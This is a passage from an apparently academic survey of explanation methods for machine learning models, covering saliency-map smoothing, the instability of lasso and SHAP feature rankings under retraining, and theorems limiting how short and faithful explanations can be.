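Whether the raw gradient should be the standard therefore depends on the use. Ye and Farnia suggest that someone debugging a misclassified image needs a map close to the raw gradient, because they are looking for that particular network's quirks. Someone using a classifier to find out which part of a retinal photograph is related to anaemia needs a map that would stay similar if the network were retrained. That seems right, but even someone debugging usually wants to know what would happen if a patch of the image were missing, and the gradient can be a poor guide to that. Closeness to the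 raw gradient is better treated as a measure of faithfulness for very small changes to the image than as a measure of faithfulness in general.

### What the averaging filters out

Mehrpanah, Gamba and colleagues (2025), in *On the Complexity-Faithfulness Trade-off of Gradient-Based Explanations*, describe smoothing in terms of frequencies. Any picture is a sum of waves of light and dark, with slow waves for broad shapes and fast waves for fine speckle. Their measure of a map's complexity is its expected frequency,

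EF = ∫ ω S(ω) dω

where S(ω) is the share of the map's power at frequency ω. A grainy map has a high expected frequency and a map made of broad patches has a low one.

They trace the grain to the network itself. Most image classifiers have used ReLU, a function that leaves positive numbers alone and replaces negative ones with zero, so its slope jumps from 0 to 1. Many such kinks together make the network's score change sharply. Mehrpanah and colleagues argue, with a proof that relies on an idealised model of neural networks, that sharp changes in the score produce fine speckle in the gradient when neighbouring pixels are strongly correlated, as they are in photographs. They tested this by swapping ReLU for a rounded version called SoftPlus,

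SoftPlus(x) = (1/β) × ln(1 + e^(βx))

which approaches ReLU as β grows. On all four image sets they tried, rounder functions gave maps with a lower expected frequency. This goes some way towards settling the doubt that Smilkov and colleagues had about the scattered bright pixels. At least some of the scatter is an accurate picture of how the network behaves.

Averaging over Gaussian noise shrinks fast waves in the network's score far more than slow ones. A wave of frequency ω keeps a fraction e^(−σ²ω²/2) of its height. With σ = 0.1, a wave of frequency 5 keeps 88% of its height, and a wave of frequency 50 keeps less than 0.0004%. This is why smoothing removed the ripples in the wavy function but kept its long-run slope.

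To measure what a method throws away, Mehrpanah and colleagues define the explanation gap between a network f and the stand-in f̃ that the method really explains:

gap = ∫ ‖∇f(x) − ∇f̃(x)‖² dx

The raw gradient has a gap of zero by definition, so the gap again measures closeness to the raw gradient. For most methods nobody can write down the stand-in, so the researchers use the change in expected frequency as a proxy. On a ReLU network trained on ImageNette, a ten-class subset of ImageNet, the raw map had an expected frequency of 0.390 in their units. SmoothGrad reduced it to 0.286, a gap of 0.104.

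A serious limitation of the proxy is that a low value is no evidence that the map highlights the right part of the image. Shifting or rotating a map does not affect the measure, which Mehrpanah and colleagues count as an advantage. A map that highlighted the wrong corner of the image with the right amount of speckle would therefore have a gap of about zero. The proxy can still show that a method has removed fine detail.

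Their more useful finding is that the rounded network's raw map had an expected frequency of 0.202, lower than that of the ReLU network's smoothed map. Its gap was zero because it had not been smoothed. Applying SmoothGrad to the rounded network changed the expected frequency by only about 0.005.

### Changing the model instead of the map

The rounded network is a different model, and its map says nothing about the ReLU network it replaces. For a developer who hasn't yet deployed anything, though, training a model with a steadier gradient avoids the choice between a raw map and a smoothed one. In *Training for Trustworthy Saliency Maps*, Bhusal and colleagues work out what the steadiness depends on in the simplest case, a single-layer model H(w·x) with weights w. When the input moves from x to x′, the gradient changes by at most

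max |H″| × ‖w‖² × ‖x′ − x‖

Here H″ is the curvature of H, the rate at which its slope changes. The maximum curvature of SoftPlus is β/4, so a smaller β makes the function rounder and its gradients more stable. ReLU's curvature has no finite limit.

Adversarial training also makes the gradient steadier. At each training step, the developer alters the images slightly in whatever way most increases the network's error, then trains on the altered images. Yeh and colleagues compared an ordinary network with an adversarially trained one on handwritten digits. Adversarial training reduced the maximum change in the gradient map from 2.32 to 0.21 and infidelity from 2.42 to 0.36. Adding SmoothGrad to the adversarially trained network barely reduced infidelity further, to 0.35. This fits Tan and Tian's claim that stable models have stable explanations without any loss of faithfulness.

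Bhusal and colleagues found that the result was less clear-cut on harder images. They trained three versions of a classifier on each of three image sets, Fashion-MNIST (greyscale pictures of clothing), CIFAR-10 and ImageNette. One version had ordinary training, one had adversarial training, and the third had adversarial training plus feature-map smoothing. The smoothing is done by a block near the start of the network that blurs its internal images, mixes them and adds the result to the unblurred originals. They then compared saliency maps for 1,000 test images that all three versions classified correctly.

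They measured sparsity by the Gini index, which is 0 when every pixel has the same score and close to 1 when a few pixels have nearly all of it. Output-side instability takes slightly altered images that keep the same predicted class, and divides the relative change in the map by the change in the network's scores. The worst case counts. For plain gradient maps the results were:

| Images | Training | Accuracy | Gini index (higher is sparser) | Output-side instability (lower is better) |
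|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fashion-MNIST | Ordinary | 89.9% | 0.54 | 11.03 |
| | Adversarial | 79.9% | 0.74 | 13.12 |
| | Adversarial + smoothing | 80.3% | 0.73 | 11.77 |
| CIFAR-10 | Ordinary | 90.9% | 0.49 | 2.33 |
| | Adversarial | 80.5% | 0.68 | 2.55 |
| | Adversarial + smoothing | 80.8% | 0.67 | 2.54 |
| ImageNette | Ordinary | 96.3% | 0.51 | 2.74 |
| | Adversarial | 70.8% | 0.53 | 2.88 |
| | Adversarial + smoothing | 66.6% | 0.54 | 2.77 |

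On CIFAR-10, adversarial training made the maps much sparser, but it worsened output-side stability and lowered accuracy by ten points. Feature-map smoothing kept the sparsity but recovered only 0.01 of the 0.22 lost in stability. It recovered about two thirds of the loss on Fashion-MNIST and more than three quarters on ImageNette, where it also lowered accuracy by another four points. On ImageNette, replacing the Gaussian filter with one that takes the mean or the median of neighbouring values reduced instability to 2.52 and 2.55 respectively, both lower than with ordinary training.

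Adversarial training had the opposite effect on input stability. When the researchers added Gaussian noise to the images, the maps of the adversarially trained networks changed less than those of the ordinary ones, and feature-map smoothing helped further. The other kind of stability may have worsened mainly because the scores became steadier, since its measure divides the change in the map by the change in the scores. Adversarial training teaches a network to keep its scores steady, which makes the divisor smaller. If a map used to change by 10% while the scores moved by 0.10, the ratio was 1. If it now changes by 6% while the scores move by 0.05, the ratio is 1.2, although the map has become more stable.

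Faithfulness mostly did not decline when Bhusal and colleagues removed the most highlighted pixels, filled them in from their surroundings, and recorded how far the output fell. On CIFAR-10, the average fall for gradient maps was 0.20 with ordinary training, 0.23 with adversarial training and 0.24 with smoothing added. For Integrated Gradients on Fashion-MNIST, it decreased from 0.32 to 0.31 to 0.28. Each figure measures a map against its own network, so a higher figure doesn't mean the map would explain the original classifier well.

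### What people thought of the maps

Bhusal and colleagues also showed gradient maps to 65 graduate students with at least a year's experience in computer vision. Each student saw maps from all three versions for 20 images, without knowing which was which. They rated each map from 1 to 5 on whether it gave enough information to understand the decision and whether it made them trust the classification. The average rating for information was 2.08 for ordinary training, 2.99 for adversarial training and 3.33 with smoothing added. For trust, the averages were 2.02, 3.08 and 3.14. When asked to pick the most comprehensible map, 58% of the students chose the smoothed version, 27% the adversarial one and 15% the ordinary one.

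These are measurements of plausibility. The students did not have to predict what a network would do, work out which features it used or spot a mistake, so the study can't show that they understood the networks any better. One student praised a map because it "better matches the object", which describes the photograph as much as the network. The trust ratings are a little worrying because the students trusted the ordinary networks least, even though these were about ten points more accurate than the others on both of the study's image sets.

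Yeh and colleagues ran a smaller study, with 16 people, that did test understanding. Each image had a bird or a frog in one half and a caption in the other. One network relied only on the picture and another only on the caption, and participants had to work out from a map which half the network was using. They were right 47% of the time with raw gradient maps and 50% with SmoothGrad, which is the rate expected from guessing, even though smoothing had reduced infidelity from 0.55 to 0.38. They were right 88% of the time with an attribution optimised to predict the effect of removing either half of the image.

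## Interchangeable features: why short lists and full rankings change between training runs

Even after smoothing, the saliency maps of two separately trained ImageNet classifiers had mostly different top pixels. Some of that difference may arise because neighbouring pixels carry much the same information, so a network can rely on either. The same thing happens in tabular data, where it is easier to study. If two features carry the same information, chance differences between training runs often determine which one appears in a short list or ranks higher in a full one.

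### Two nearly identical columns

Suppose a lender records each applicant's income twice, once from a payslip and once from a tax form, and the tax figure is always 1% larger. The lender wants to predict an outcome that is exactly 10 times the smaller figure. A linear model with weight a on the payslip column and weight b on the tax column predicts it perfectly whenever

a + 1.01b = 10

Infinitely many pairs of weights satisfy this equation, so the choice between them depends on how the training procedure penalises large weights.

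The lasso is a form of regression that penalises the sum of the absolute weights, |a| + |b|. Using only the payslip column costs 10, using only the tax column costs 9.90, and any mixture costs something in between, so the lasso puts all the weight on the tax column. If the payslip figure were the larger one, all the weight would go there instead. Ridge regression penalises a² + b², which makes one large weight much more expensive than two medium ones, so it splits the weight almost evenly. With penalties small enough that they hardly shrink the total, the weights are:

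| | Tax figure 1% larger | Payslip figure 1% larger |
|---|---|---|
| Lasso (payslip, tax) | 0, 9.90 | 9.90, 0 |
| Ridge (payslip, tax) | 4.95, 5.00 | 5.00, 4.95 |

The lasso and ridge models make the same predictions, and each set of weights describes its own model exactly. The lasso's explanation is sparse but changes completely when the scales swap, while ridge's includes both columns and hardly changes. A ranking of the ridge weights would still flip from tax first to payslip first, because a ranking leaves out how close the two weights are.

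Analysts usually rescale columns to the same spread, which removes the influence of units. The lasso's choice then tends to depend on which column happens to track the outcome slightly better in the sample. *ControlBurn* (2021), a method for building forests of decision trees from few features, has the same weakness. When features are highly correlated, an arbitrarily small change to the data can change which ones it selects. The paper groups LIME with the lasso as sparse, and SHAP with ridge as more stable but not sparse. This grouping is only partly right for stability under retraining. If SHAP fills in unknown features from the whole population, it gives the lasso model's unused column a score of zero, so it is no more stable than the model it explains.

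Arbitrary choices made before fitting can also change a sparse model's results. Economists often have redundant columns, such as an indicator for every region, and drop some of them before fitting a model. Ordinary least squares, which has no penalty, gives the same estimate of the effect they are studying whichever columns they drop. *The Fragility of Sparsity* (Kolesár, Müller and Roelsgaard, 2026) shows that lasso-based estimates do not. It reanalyses a study of whether wartime deaths among white soldiers opened semi-skilled jobs to Black workers in the American South. The estimated effect ranged from 0.24 to 0.66 depending on which redundant columns were dropped, although the original estimate had a standard error of only 0.17. Least squares can be less precise, however. In the paper's reanalysis of a study on abortion and violent crime, the least squares estimate had a standard error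 of 0.755, compared with 0.112 for the lasso-based estimate.

### Why a sparse learning algorithm cannot be stable

Xu, Caramanis and Mannor (2012), in *Sparse Algorithms Are Not Stable*, proved that sparsity and stability conflict for learning algorithms in general. In their theorem, an algorithm is sparse if, whenever two feature columns are identical, at least one of its optimal solutions gives weight to only one of them. It is stable if removing any one example from any training set changes the trained model's loss (its error) on any case by at most a small amount β, which should shrink as the training set grows.

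For ridge regression, β shrinks in proportion to one over the number of examples. *Robust Regression and Lasso* by Xu, Caramanis and Mannor (2008) shows that for the lasso, β does not shrink as examples are added. It stays at least as large as the worst error that the lasso with half as many features could make on a case whose correct answer is zero.

The proof duplicates every column and adds one example in which the copies differ. In the lender's case, suppose that nine applicants each have a payslip income equal to their tax income, and an outcome of 10 times that income. A tenth applicant has a payslip income of 0, a tax income of 1 and an outcome of 0.

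1. Trained on all ten applicants, the lasso can put its weight on the payslip column alone. It then predicts 0 for the tenth applicant, which is correct.
2. Without the tenth applicant the two columns are identical, so putting all the weight on the tax column is just as good. That model predicts 10 for the tenth applicant.

Removing one example changed the error from 0 to 10, and adding more applicants like the first nine would not help. In step 2 the lasso could equally well have kept the payslip column, but a small change to the data breaks this tie. If the tax figure is 1% larger for the nine applicants, the lasso has to use the tax column when the tenth applicant is missing, and it still relies almost entirely on the payslip column when the tenth is present.

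The theorem is about loss, but it also implies that explanations can be unstable. In a linear model, the error on an input of ordinary size can change a lot only if the weights do, so the lasso's weights must be unstable in the worst case, and so must any explanation that reports them. However, stable loss does not guarantee a stable explanation. If payslip and tax income agreed for everyone who could ever apply, switching columns would change no prediction and no loss, but the explanation would name a different feature.

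When LIME keeps only a few features, it is a sparse learning algorithm trained on altered copies of the input, so the theorem limits its sampling stability. The practical effect may be small, because LIME usually switches features on and off independently, which makes near-duplicate columns less common in its samples than in the original data.

A different definition of stability can also remove the conflict. *Post-Selection Inference via Algorithmic Stability* (2020) proves that a lasso with random noise added at each step is stable, meaning that the probability of any particular result hardly depends on the data sample. The same guarantee covers the list of features with non-zero weights. This helps in calculating valid error bars, but it doesn't ensure that two runs produce the same list. For example, tossing a coin to choose between the payslip and tax columns is perfectly stable by this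 definition, yet two runs would disagree half the time.

*Stability Selection* (2008) aims for a list that stays much the same between runs. It runs the lasso on many random subsamples and keeps the features selected in a large enough share of them. With a version of the lasso that varies each feature's penalty at random, the method probably selects no irrelevant features and misses only relevant ones with small effects. For 100 features, the guaranteed probability of this is at least 95%. But the guarantee assumes that features in small groups are not too close to duplicating one another. If income has a near-duplicate, each may appear in about half the runs, and a 60% threshold would then drop both, even if income is the best predictor in the data.

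When features duplicate one another, it seems better to report that any of them could be used. *Quantifying uncertainty and stability among highly correlated predictors* (2025) proposes finding several stable models and naming the features that can replace one another. If X₁ duplicates X₂ and X₃ duplicates X₄, there are four good models, each with one feature from each pair. Ten such pairs would give 1,024 models, but "one from each pair" is still a short description. This description is longer than the lasso's list, but it stays correct when the lasso changes its selection.

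### The impossibility of a faithful, stable and complete ranking

A ranking can include every feature, but it still has to put one of two duplicates first. Caraker, Arnold and Rhoads (2026), in *The Attribution Impossibility*, turn this into a theorem. Their attribution is a single score for how much a feature matters to a whole model, such as its average absolute SHAP score over many cases. They ask three things of a ranking:

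- It is faithful to a model if it puts feature j above feature k whenever j has the higher score in that model.
- It is stable if it is the same for every model that training might produce.
- It is complete if it decides every pair, with no ties.

Some authors also use "completeness" for the way SHAP scores add up, which is a different property that the theorem does not involve.

The theorem requires only the Rashomon property, which Caraker and colleagues name after the Rashomon set, the set of different models that fit the same data about equally well. For any two features j and k in a correlated group, one model must give j the higher score and another must give k the higher score. The theorem follows because a complete ranking must put one above the other, say j above k. A stable ranking then puts j above k for every model, including the one that gives k the higher score, so it is not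 faithful to that model.

Taken literally, these definitions make completeness redundant. A ranking that ties j and k is already unfaithful to both models, since each model ranks one above the other. The conflict involves all three properties only if faithfulness means never contradicting the model's order, which allows ties. This weaker reading is the sensible one, and the proof still works under it.

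The theorem matters only as far as its condition holds in practice. Caraker and colleagues give a good argument that it often does. Suppose that swapping payslip income and tax-form income would leave the statistics of the data unchanged. Then for any model that relies more on the payslip, swapping its two inputs gives an equally accurate model that relies more on the tax form. If the training procedure has no built-in bias towards either input, it is equally likely to produce either model, so each feature has an even chance of ranking above the other.

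They conclude that two families of methods remain. Methods in the first family explain a single model and rank every pair of features, but their rankings can change with each training run. Methods in the second average over many models and report ties. Ranking features alphabetically is technically a third option, since it is stable and complete, but for two symmetric features it contradicts half the models and is no more informative than a tie. The classification also leaves out methods that return probabilities, intervals or sets of rankings, so it doesn't cover a list of features that can substitute for one another.

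### How often rankings change in practice

Caraker and colleagues trained 50 gradient-boosted models on a standard dataset of breast tumour measurements. These models build small decision trees in sequence, each correcting the errors of the earlier ones. The perimeter and area of the largest cell nuclei have a correlation of 0.98, and their order by SHAP importance flipped between training runs 48% of the time, close to the maximum of 50%.

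Correlated features swap places between training runs only if they are also about equally important. In a dataset of consumer loans, a borrower's age and the length of their credit history have a correlation of 0.86, but age contributes about three times as much to the predictions, and their order never changed. How close in importance the features must be is less clear. In the paper's simulations with a correlation of 0.9 and true effects that differed by 0.2, the order flipped 48% of the time in one experiment and never in another.

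The stability of a ranking also depends on the type of model. On the tumour data, 37% of all pairs of features changed order in more than 10% of comparisons between gradient-boosted models, and 87% did so between neural networks. To check whether SHAP's own random sampling was responsible, Caraker and colleagues reran SHAP 20 times on one fixed network. Only 11% of pairs were unstable across these runs, and the order of perimeter and area never changed, so most of the instability came from retraining.

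To find out how common the problem is, they trained 20 gradient-boosted models with different seeds on each of 77 public datasets. A dataset counted as unstable if at least one pair of features with a correlation above 0.5 swapped order in more than 10% of the models. By this standard, 52 datasets (68%) were unstable. The rate was 35% for datasets with fewer than 20 features and 93% for those with 20 or more.

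A dataset counts toward that figure if it has even one unstable pair, which may be near the bottom of the ranking, so the figure does not mean that 68% of rankings are wrong. Wide datasets have many chances to contain such a pair, since 100 features make 4,950 pairs. Caraker and colleagues call 68% a conservative lower bound, because a test with 20 models often misses a pair whose order reverses just over 10% of the time. But the test can also wrongly flag a pair. They calculate that one that reverses in only 5% of models still crosses the threshold 7.5% of the time. If a dataset had 20 such pairs and they behaved independently, the chance of at least one crossing it would be 79%. It seems safe to say that unstable pairs are common in wide tables, but the exact percentage is less reliable.

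### Averaging over many models

As a remedy, Caraker and colleagues propose training at least 25 models with different seeds, computing each feature's average absolute SHAP score in every model, and averaging those scores over the models. The random part of the average shrinks as models are added, so features with equal expected importance get nearly equal scores.

They will almost never be exactly equal, so the method needs a rule for declaring a tie. For M models, Caraker and colleagues calculate

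Z = |average gap between the two scores| / (standard deviation of the gap / √M)

and treat the order as unreliable when Z is below 1.96. If the gap between payslip and tax income averages 0.02 over 25 models, with a standard deviation of 0.10, Z is 1 and the two are tied. If the average gap is 0.06, Z is 3 and the order stands.

In simulations, averaging over 25 models reduced flips within correlated groups from between 16% and 19% to between 3% and 4%. The tumour data were harder. For perimeter and area, the order flipped 45% of the time with single models and still flipped 30% of the time with averages of 25. It stopped flipping at 50, but this probably means little, because the researchers had only 50 models in total, and every average of all 50 is the same average. Their own formula for keeping flips below 5% is

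M ≥ 2.71 × (standard deviation of the gap)² / (average gap)²

which gives about 120 models for this pair. For two features with no true gap, no number of models is enough, and a tie is the only stable answer.

### What an averaged explanation describes

A medical researcher who wants to know which tumour measurements predict cancer can learn what the data support by averaging explanations over many models. If equally good models disagree about whether perimeter or area matters more, the data do not show which should rank higher, and a paper that ranks them using a single model may be reporting a result of the random seed.

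Averaging feature importance across models can mislead a rejected loan applicant, who wants to know why one particular model rejected them. Suppose half of the lender's possible models use only income from the payslip and half use only income from the tax form. The average gives both features equal importance, though no single model does. If the deployed model uses only the payslip, an applicant who corrects an error on the tax form will be rejected again.

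Caraker and colleagues simulated a lender whose applicants had five correlated kinds of income, such as salary and bonus. For 43% of the 6,602 rejected applicants, the main reason given for the rejection depended on which of 25 models produced the explanation. In a similar case involving income and debt-to-income ratio, they suggest telling applicants that the two are jointly the main risk factors. That wording would stay the same after retraining, but it could be false of the model that rejected the applicant. They accept this limit elsewhere, and recommend debugging a deployed model with that model's own SHAP scores and a warning about instability.

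The same objection applies to their claim that SHAP cannot reliably show whether a lender's model uses postcode as a stand-in for race. Audits of two separately trained models may well reach opposite conclusions, but that may be because the models differ. An auditor of the deployed model needs to know what that model does, and averaging in 24 models that nobody uses would make the answer less accurate.

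As with SmoothGrad, the mismatch disappears if the lender deploys a system that averages the predictions of all 25 models, which means running 25 models for every application. The system's SHAP scores are exactly the averages of the individual models' scores. This holds for ordinary signed SHAP scores but not for average absolute scores, because positive and negative contributions from different models can cancel in the combined prediction.

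Another option is to share the credit within a single model by having SHAP fill in unknown features with values that are typical given the known features. Suppose the two incomes follow a joint normal distribution, each with a standard deviation of 1 and a correlation of 0.98, and the model's output is 10 times payslip income. For an applicant one standard deviation above average on both, filling in values from the whole population gives the payslip a score of 10 and the tax form 0. Filling in typical values gives them 5.1 and 4.9. If retraining produces a model that uses only the tax form, the first method's scores swap to 0 and 10, while the second's change only slightly, to 4.9 and 5.1.

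The second method's scores are therefore much more stable, although their order still flips. The tradeoff is that the method gives almost half the credit to a column that the model ignores. That is acceptable for showing which information the prediction reflects, but wrong for showing which entry on the form would change it.

The lender could also report one total for income, without dividing it between the two columns. In the example, the total is 10 under both methods and for both models, so the explanation stays the same. The applicant learns that income mattered, but not which income record to correct.

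## How short a faithful explanation can be

A short list of features may change when a model is retrained, and each list may still be right about its own model. But some models have no correct short explanation, because there are far more possible models than short explanations.

### Counting rules and descriptions

Suppose a lender decides on the basis of five yes-or-no facts about each applicant. These facts can combine in 2⁵ = 32 ways, and a rule must approve or reject each combination, so there are 2³² possible rules, about 4.3 billion. An explanation of at most 20 bits (zeros and ones) can take fewer than 2²¹ forms, about 2.1 million, and each form can describe only one rule. Fewer than 0.05% of the rules therefore have an exact description of that length, however the language of explanations is designed. Rao (2025), in *The Limits of AI Explainability*, states the general result that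 at most 2^(k+1) − 1 functions have a description of k bits or fewer.

Allowing mistakes quickly weakens this limit when the rules are small. A description that may be wrong about one of the 32 applicants fits 33 rules instead of one, so 20 bits could cover up to 1.6% of the rules. With two mistakes allowed, the figure rises to 26%, and with three, the count no longer rules out covering all of them. The limit weakens less for larger rules. With ten yes-or-no facts there are 1,024 possible applicants, and for more than 99.7% of the rules, no 20-bit description is right about even 60% of the applicants, when guessing would be right about roughly 50%.

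These statements apply to most rules, but a trained model is not a rule drawn at random. One of the 4.3 billion rules takes only eight words to state: "Approve anyone with both a job and savings." For a particular model, the relevant measure is its Kolmogorov complexity, the length of the shortest program that reproduces it. For a network with a million 16-bit weights, this is at most about 16 million bits plus the length of the code that runs it. A much shorter program might exist, but no algorithm can compute the shortest length in general.

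Rao uses this quantity to plot error against description length. Any explanation shorter than the model's Kolmogorov complexity must be wrong on some input. This bound is weak, because the error could affect only one input in a trillion. Rao gets stronger bounds for models whose output can change only at a limited rate. For these models, the length needed grows exponentially with the number of features, but only polynomially as the permitted error shrinks. For example, a lookup table that splits each feature into ten intervals and stores one output per cell has 100 cells for two features and 10 billion for ten. Halving the width of the intervals makes the table 4 times larger with two features and 1,024 times larger with ten.

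The table is a worst case, because a linear model with ten features needs only eleven numbers. Rao also finds that an explanation confined to one region of inputs can be much shorter than one for the whole model. Rao ends by claiming that no regulatory framework can combine unrestricted AI capabilities, explanations people can understand and negligible error. This holds if "unrestricted" includes models with no short approximation. Researchers have to measure whether the models in use are like that, as they do when they compare a circuit's size with how much of the behaviour it recovers.

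### A limit for models that perform well

Suzuki and Wang (2026), in *Fundamental Limitation in Explaining AI*, try to replace the random rule with a model that is good at a hard task. They prove that four conditions cannot all hold, and each has a mathematical stand-in:

- *A complex environment.* C(y|x) is the length of the shortest program that prints the right output y when given the input x. The environment is complex if this is large on average.
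- *Good performance.* If the model gives the right output a probability of Q(y|x), its surprise is −log₂ Q(y|x) bits. This is 0 for a model that is certain of the right output, and 10 for one that gives it a probability of 1/1,024.
- *A short explanation.* Its length is ℓ bits. Suzuki and Wang don't try to define interpretability, and need only the premise that nobody can understand an explanation too long to read.
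- *Complete faithfulness.* A fixed program can calculate the model's probability for every output from the explanation, to any precision.

The theorem is that

surprise + ℓ + 2 log₂(ℓ + 1) ≥ C(y|x) + c

where the constant c is the same for every model and every input. The same inequality holds for averages over the environment. It can be understood in terms of data compression:

1. From a completely faithful explanation for x, a program can recover the model's probabilities for all outputs.
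2. Given those probabilities, a standard code can pick out the output y in about as many bits as the model's surprise, because likely outputs get short codewords.
3. The explanation and the codeword together therefore amount to a program that prints y, and that program cannot be shorter than the shortest one. The logarithmic term pays for marking where the explanation ends.

Suppose the shortest program for the right output is 1,000 bits long, and ignore c. A model that gives this output a probability of one half has a surprise of 1 bit, so its explanation needs about 980 bits. The explanation of a poor model with a surprise of 900 bits could be as short as about 90 bits.

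The theorem still allows short explanations in some cases. If the task is simple, such as copying the input, a perfect model has a short and completely faithful explanation. If people will accept a surrogate, a simpler and less accurate model, in place of the original, they can explain the surrogate completely. Otherwise they have to give up complete faithfulness and explain only the behaviour that matters for their purpose, which is what Suzuki and Wang recommend. Suzuki and Wang also answer the objection that a long explanation can be easy to follow if it is repetitive. The digits 01 written a million times are easy to grasp, but a one-line program can replace them, and the theorem rules out short replacements too.

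They conclude that AI governance should assume explanations are never completely faithful. That may be wise, but the theorem supports it less than it first appears to. The theorem gives no useful bound for yes-or-no decisions, because a very short program can print "yes" or "no", so C(y|x) is never more than a small constant. Getting a bound for the lender's rule requires treating the whole table of 32 decisions as a single output, which returns to the counting argument. The 980 bits in the example above are only 140 characters of plain text. For a chatbot that always gives the same reply to a prompt, the reply counts as a completely faithful explanation of what the chatbot does with that prompt.

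Noise in the output does not by itself require a longer explanation. If the right output is a string of coin flips, C(y|x) is large, but so is the surprisal under the best possible model, and "every string is equally likely" is a short and perfect explanation. The explanation only has to make up the difference between C(y|x) and that surprisal. Suzuki and Wang show that the difference does not vanish in general, but they accept that nobody can compute it for a real environment, so its size for ordinary text is unknown. The theorem also covers only completely faithful explanations. Rao asks how much error an explanation of a given length must have, while Suzuki and Wang leave explanations with small errors to future work.

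### Attributions that cannot settle a simple question

An explanation that covers only part of a model's behaviour can still be useful if it answers the question someone has. In *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution*, Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues (2022) studied whether attributions can answer questions about one feature, such as whether raising it would raise the output.

They consider attributions with two properties, both of which SHAP and Integrated Gradients have. First, the scores must add up to the output minus the average output over some baseline data. Second, if the model is a sum of separate functions, one per feature, each feature must get the same score it would get if its function were the whole model.

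A single feature is enough to show the problem. Suppose a feature a is spread evenly between 0 and 10 among applicants, and one applicant has a = 5. The models a, 10 − a and a constant 5 all give this applicant a 5, and all have an average output of 5. The SHAP score is the applicant's output minus the average, so it is 0 for all three models. Yet raising a helps the applicant under the first model, hurts under the second, and does nothing under the third. A nonzero score can also mislead. Suppose a model outputs 10 − a when a is between 4 and 6, and less than 10 − a elsewhere, so that its average output is 3. The applicant's SHAP score is now +2, but raising a still lowers the output.

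Bilodeau and colleagues prove that for any behaviour near the input and any score, some model has both. The proof requires baseline data that extend beyond the neighbourhood of the input, and a set of possible models rich enough to include ones that behave one way inside the neighbourhood and another way outside it. Reasonably large ReLU networks are rich enough.

The researchers express the consequence as a test in which a user looks at the attribution and decides between two possible behaviours, such as a rising or falling output. They prove that the user's chance of being right when the output is rising and the chance of being right when it is falling, each taken for the least favourable model, never add up to more than 1. Tossing a coin gives 0.5 and 0.5, and always answering "rising" gives 1 and 0, so no way of reading the attribution has a better guarantee than ignoring it. "No better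 than random guessing" refers to this worst-case guarantee and does not mean that SHAP is wrong half the time on ordinary models.

The result applies to recourse (should the applicant raise or lower this feature?) and to spurious features (does a watermark on an X-ray affect the diagnosis?). People draw such conclusions in practice. Bilodeau and colleagues cite a clinical-trial study that used Shapley values close to zero as the evidence that certain eligibility criteria had no effect on patients' survival. The theorem also goes further than Fokkema and colleagues' theorem, because the problem it describes can arise at any input, while their recourse problem arises only at particular inputs.

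The guarantee concerns the worst case, so average performance matters too. Bilodeau and colleagues trained ten networks on each of eight datasets and moved one feature at a time by up to 10% of its range to see how each network responded. In almost all the experiments, SHAP and Integrated Gradients predicted the response about as well as random guessing. The gradient, SmoothGrad and LIME sometimes did much better on tabular data. On images, every method was near guessing, but each feature was a single pixel, and people rarely use a saliency map to ask about one pixel.

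The gradient has exactly as many numbers as the SHAP attribution, yet it perfectly describes the model's sensitivity to small enough changes. So SHAP fails here because of what its scores have to account for, not because the explanation is too short. They must cover the whole difference between the model's output for the applicant and its average output, which depends on how the model treats people quite unlike the applicant.

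Zhang and colleagues (2023), cited by Suzuki and Wang, proved that explanations that work by removing features, as SHAP does, cannot always have three properties at once, an "impossible trinity". The explanation should belong to a class of functions chosen in advance as interpretable, such as sums of one score per feature, match the output when all the features are present (efficiency), and still match it when some are removed (consistency). The lender who gives 10 points to applicants with both a job and savings is an example. SHAP's explanation, an average of 2.5 plus 3.75 for each feature, gives the correct 10, but when only the job is known it gives 6.25 instead of the expected score of 5. No other pair of scores works, because getting from 2.5 to 5 allows only 2.5 points per feature, which brings the total for both to 7.5 instead of 10. Adding a third number for the combination of job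 and savings would make the explanation exact, but with many features an exact explanation can need a separate number for every subset of them, and then it is no longer short.

Bilodeau and colleagues suggest answering questions about one feature by running the model many times. Suppose the output never changes faster than the input, and we want to know whether a 5% change in a feature can move the output by more than 1%. By their formula, five random trials detect such an effect at least 92% of the time, without false alarms. The number of trials needed grows exponentially with the number of features changed together, and reaches roughly 20,000 for ten pixels of a watermark.

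### Explanations that rule nothing out

An explanation can be short and entirely true because it has no content, as in "The application was rejected because the model rejected it." *Informative Post-Hoc Explanations Only Exist for Simple Functions* (Günther, Szabados and colleagues, 2025) defines how informative an explanation is by how much it narrows down the possible models.

The definition of an *informative* explanation starts from the set of models that the user considers possible, for instance all decision trees of depth three. Once the user sees the prediction for one input, only the models that make this prediction remain, and once the user sees the explanation, only those that would also receive the same explanation remain. The explanation is informative if this last set is less flexible than the set left by the prediction alone, as measured by Rademacher complexity. This is how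 well, on average, the best-fitting model in a set matches random labels of +1 and −1 attached to random inputs. A set with a single model scores 0, because it cannot adapt to the labels.

The gradient is informative if the user knows that the model is linear, because infinitely many linear functions pass through the predicted value but only one also has the right slope. It is not informative if the user knows only that the model is differentiable, since any function in the set can be bent within a tiny region around the input to have the required slope and still match the random labels everywhere else. The same is true if the user knows only that the model is linear apart from small, fast waves, because the gradient at one point then reflects the waves and gives no information about the trend.

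SHAP takes in much more of the input space than the gradient does. Günther and colleagues prove that SHAP is informative for decision trees of limited depth, given enough inputs to test on, but not for trees of unlimited depth. An applicant's SHAP scores depend on the average output and on the outputs for people who share at least one exact feature value with that applicant. A deep enough tree can handle those people separately and treat everyone else in any way. SHAP is uninformative even for additive models when their components are trees of unlimited depth, although its scores then give the exact contribution of each component for that applicant.

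The definition counts any reduction in flexibility, however small, but it is too strict about explanations of single decisions. Günther and colleagues prove that a counterfactual explanation is uninformative when the user knows only that the model is differentiable, because it reveals almost nothing about how the model treats other people. A rejected applicant who learns that 100 more in savings would have led to approval may not mind that. The definition suits auditors, who want to know about the model as a whole, better than it suits someone contesting one decision.

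A developer can make an uninformative explanation informative in two ways. The first is to disclose that the model is simple or changes slowly. For the gradient, this requires a limit on how fast the slope changes as well as a limit on the slope itself. The second is to guarantee that the explanation is stable: within a distance r of the input, the gradient changes by at most δ times the change in the input. Günther and colleagues prove that with this guarantee the gradient becomes informative even when the user knows only that the slopes are bounded. Input stability adds information because a stable gradient describes a whole neighbourhood rather than one point. The guarantee has to be true, and for an unstable model it can hold only with a tiny r or a large δ. A year later, the same group proposed explanation cards, which apply the idea by stating where an explanation holds.

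### Short and exact explanations of one decision

All these limits apply to explanations meant to reproduce a model or show how it behaves on other inputs. A single decision can have a short explanation that is exactly right, even when the model uses hundreds of features.

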